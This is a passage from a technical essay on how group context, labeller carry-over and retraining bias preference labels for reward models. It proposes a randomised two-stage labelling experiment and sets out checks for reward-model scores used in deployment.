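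This approach doesn't handle fatigue or learning, because they accumulate instead of fading. It also doesn't handle retraining, in which the labels from one round shape all the responses in the next. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a shift in labels from 50% to 53% raises the reward difference by 0.12. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ for departing from the starting model, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3.

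Labellers in the second round may still judge each group only by its contents, so partial interference can hold given those contents. But the contents now depend on earlier labels. If the first round favoured long answers, a long answer will compete with more long answers in the second round and may win less often, even though labellers' preferences haven't changed. A developer who wants to compare rounds should therefore include some of the same groups of old responses in both.

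### A two-stage labelling experiment

A developer could measure many of these effects together by adapting the two-stage design from vaccine trials. Suppose that for each of 2,000 prompts, the developer chooses a long response, A, a short response, B, 12 plain drafts and a corrected version of each draft, and keeps them all unchanged until labelling ends.

1. For each prompt, chance sets the group size at four or eight and the correction level at low or high. Each draft shown has a 1/4 chance of being corrected at the low level and 3/4 at the high level.
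2. The developer forms two groups per prompt at those settings. Both contain A and B, and different drafts fill the other places. Chance determines the drafts, which of them are corrected, their order on the page and the labeller.
3. Labellers rank each group in full. They work through their tasks in separate random orders and rank a few groups twice.
4. Other labellers, also chosen at random, score the same responses one at a time and mark each as acceptable or not. Nobody in this arm sees two responses to the same prompt.

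A and B link the two groups, so all the responses to a prompt can share a scale if their worths don't shift. Each comparison then estimates a different effect:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Corrected against plain drafts, same level and size | Direct effect of a correction |
| Plain drafts at the high level against the low level, same size | Indirect effect of correcting companions |
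| Corrected drafts at the high level against plain drafts at the low level, same size | Total effect |
| All drafts at the high level against the low level, same size | Overall effect on drafts, at the expense of A and B |
| How often A ranks above B, high level against low | Context effect of corrected companions |
| How often A ranks above B, groups of eight against four | Effect of group size on the judgement |
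| How often A ranks above B, A shown before B against after | Effect of order on the page |
| How often A ranks above B, after a high-level task against a low-level one | Carry-over between tasks |
| Corrected against plain drafts, scored singly | Effect of a correction without companions |

The developer decides at random, separately for each draft, whether to correct it, so corrected and plain drafts have the same mix of companions on average. If the developer instead corrected every draft in some groups and none in others, the ranks would not show the direct effect, just as Kilpatrick and colleagues found for trials that randomise only whole clusters. Because ranks always have the same average, only the singly scored arm can show whether corrections improve all the responses at once.

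The experiment provides about 2,000 groups at each correction level. If the order of A and B has a correlation of 0.2 between a prompt's two groups, these are equivalent to about 1,670 independent rankings, slightly more than the 1,500 per level that the pair-order test needs to detect a fall from 60% to 55%. Repeated rankings measure how often labellers contradict themselves, and the developer can repeat close comparisons more often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded pairs from its model tests if people had called one response only slightly better, because their judgements of those pairs were so inconsistent.

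### From labelled groups to deployment

After training, a reward model scores responses that no labeller has ranked. These often come from a stronger language model than the one that wrote the training responses. Different uses of the scores require different things to stay constant.

| Use | What must still hold |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses to one prompt | The order of their rewards |
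| Training a language model with a fixed penalty | The differences between rewards for one prompt |
| Filtering responses to many prompts | The differences, and the levels across prompts |
| Accepting responses above a fixed score | The levels, and the standard behind the cut-off |

All four uses assume that the same people would value the same features in a response if the other responses in its group changed or were removed. A user who receives only one answer has nothing to compare it with, so they may not notice a fault that stood out in a group.

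A stronger model can change what labellers pay attention to. Suppose a friendly tone adds only 0.2 to a response's reward when the response appears beside drafts with factual errors, but adds 1 when every response is accurate. A reward model trained on the weaker drafts would predict that labellers choose the friendlier of two accurate responses 55% of the time, when they would actually choose it 73% of the time. The reward model would rank the two responses correctly but give the language model too little reward for friendliness. With best-of-K labels, a stronger model can also change how often similar responses divide labellers' choices between them.

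Accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak check for these problems. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses in a small reward model, and reversing about 33% halved it in a larger one. A reward model's own scores can't reveal the problem either. With half the labels reversed, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random, but the reward of the selected response still rose with the number of candidates.

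A more informative check is to have labellers rank a sample of groups that each contain responses from the new model and at least two of the old responses. The old responses link the new groups to the original data, and any change in the old responses' relative order shows that the labellers or the context effects have changed. The developer can also compare predicted and actual win rates for the new responses, which tests the size of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards.
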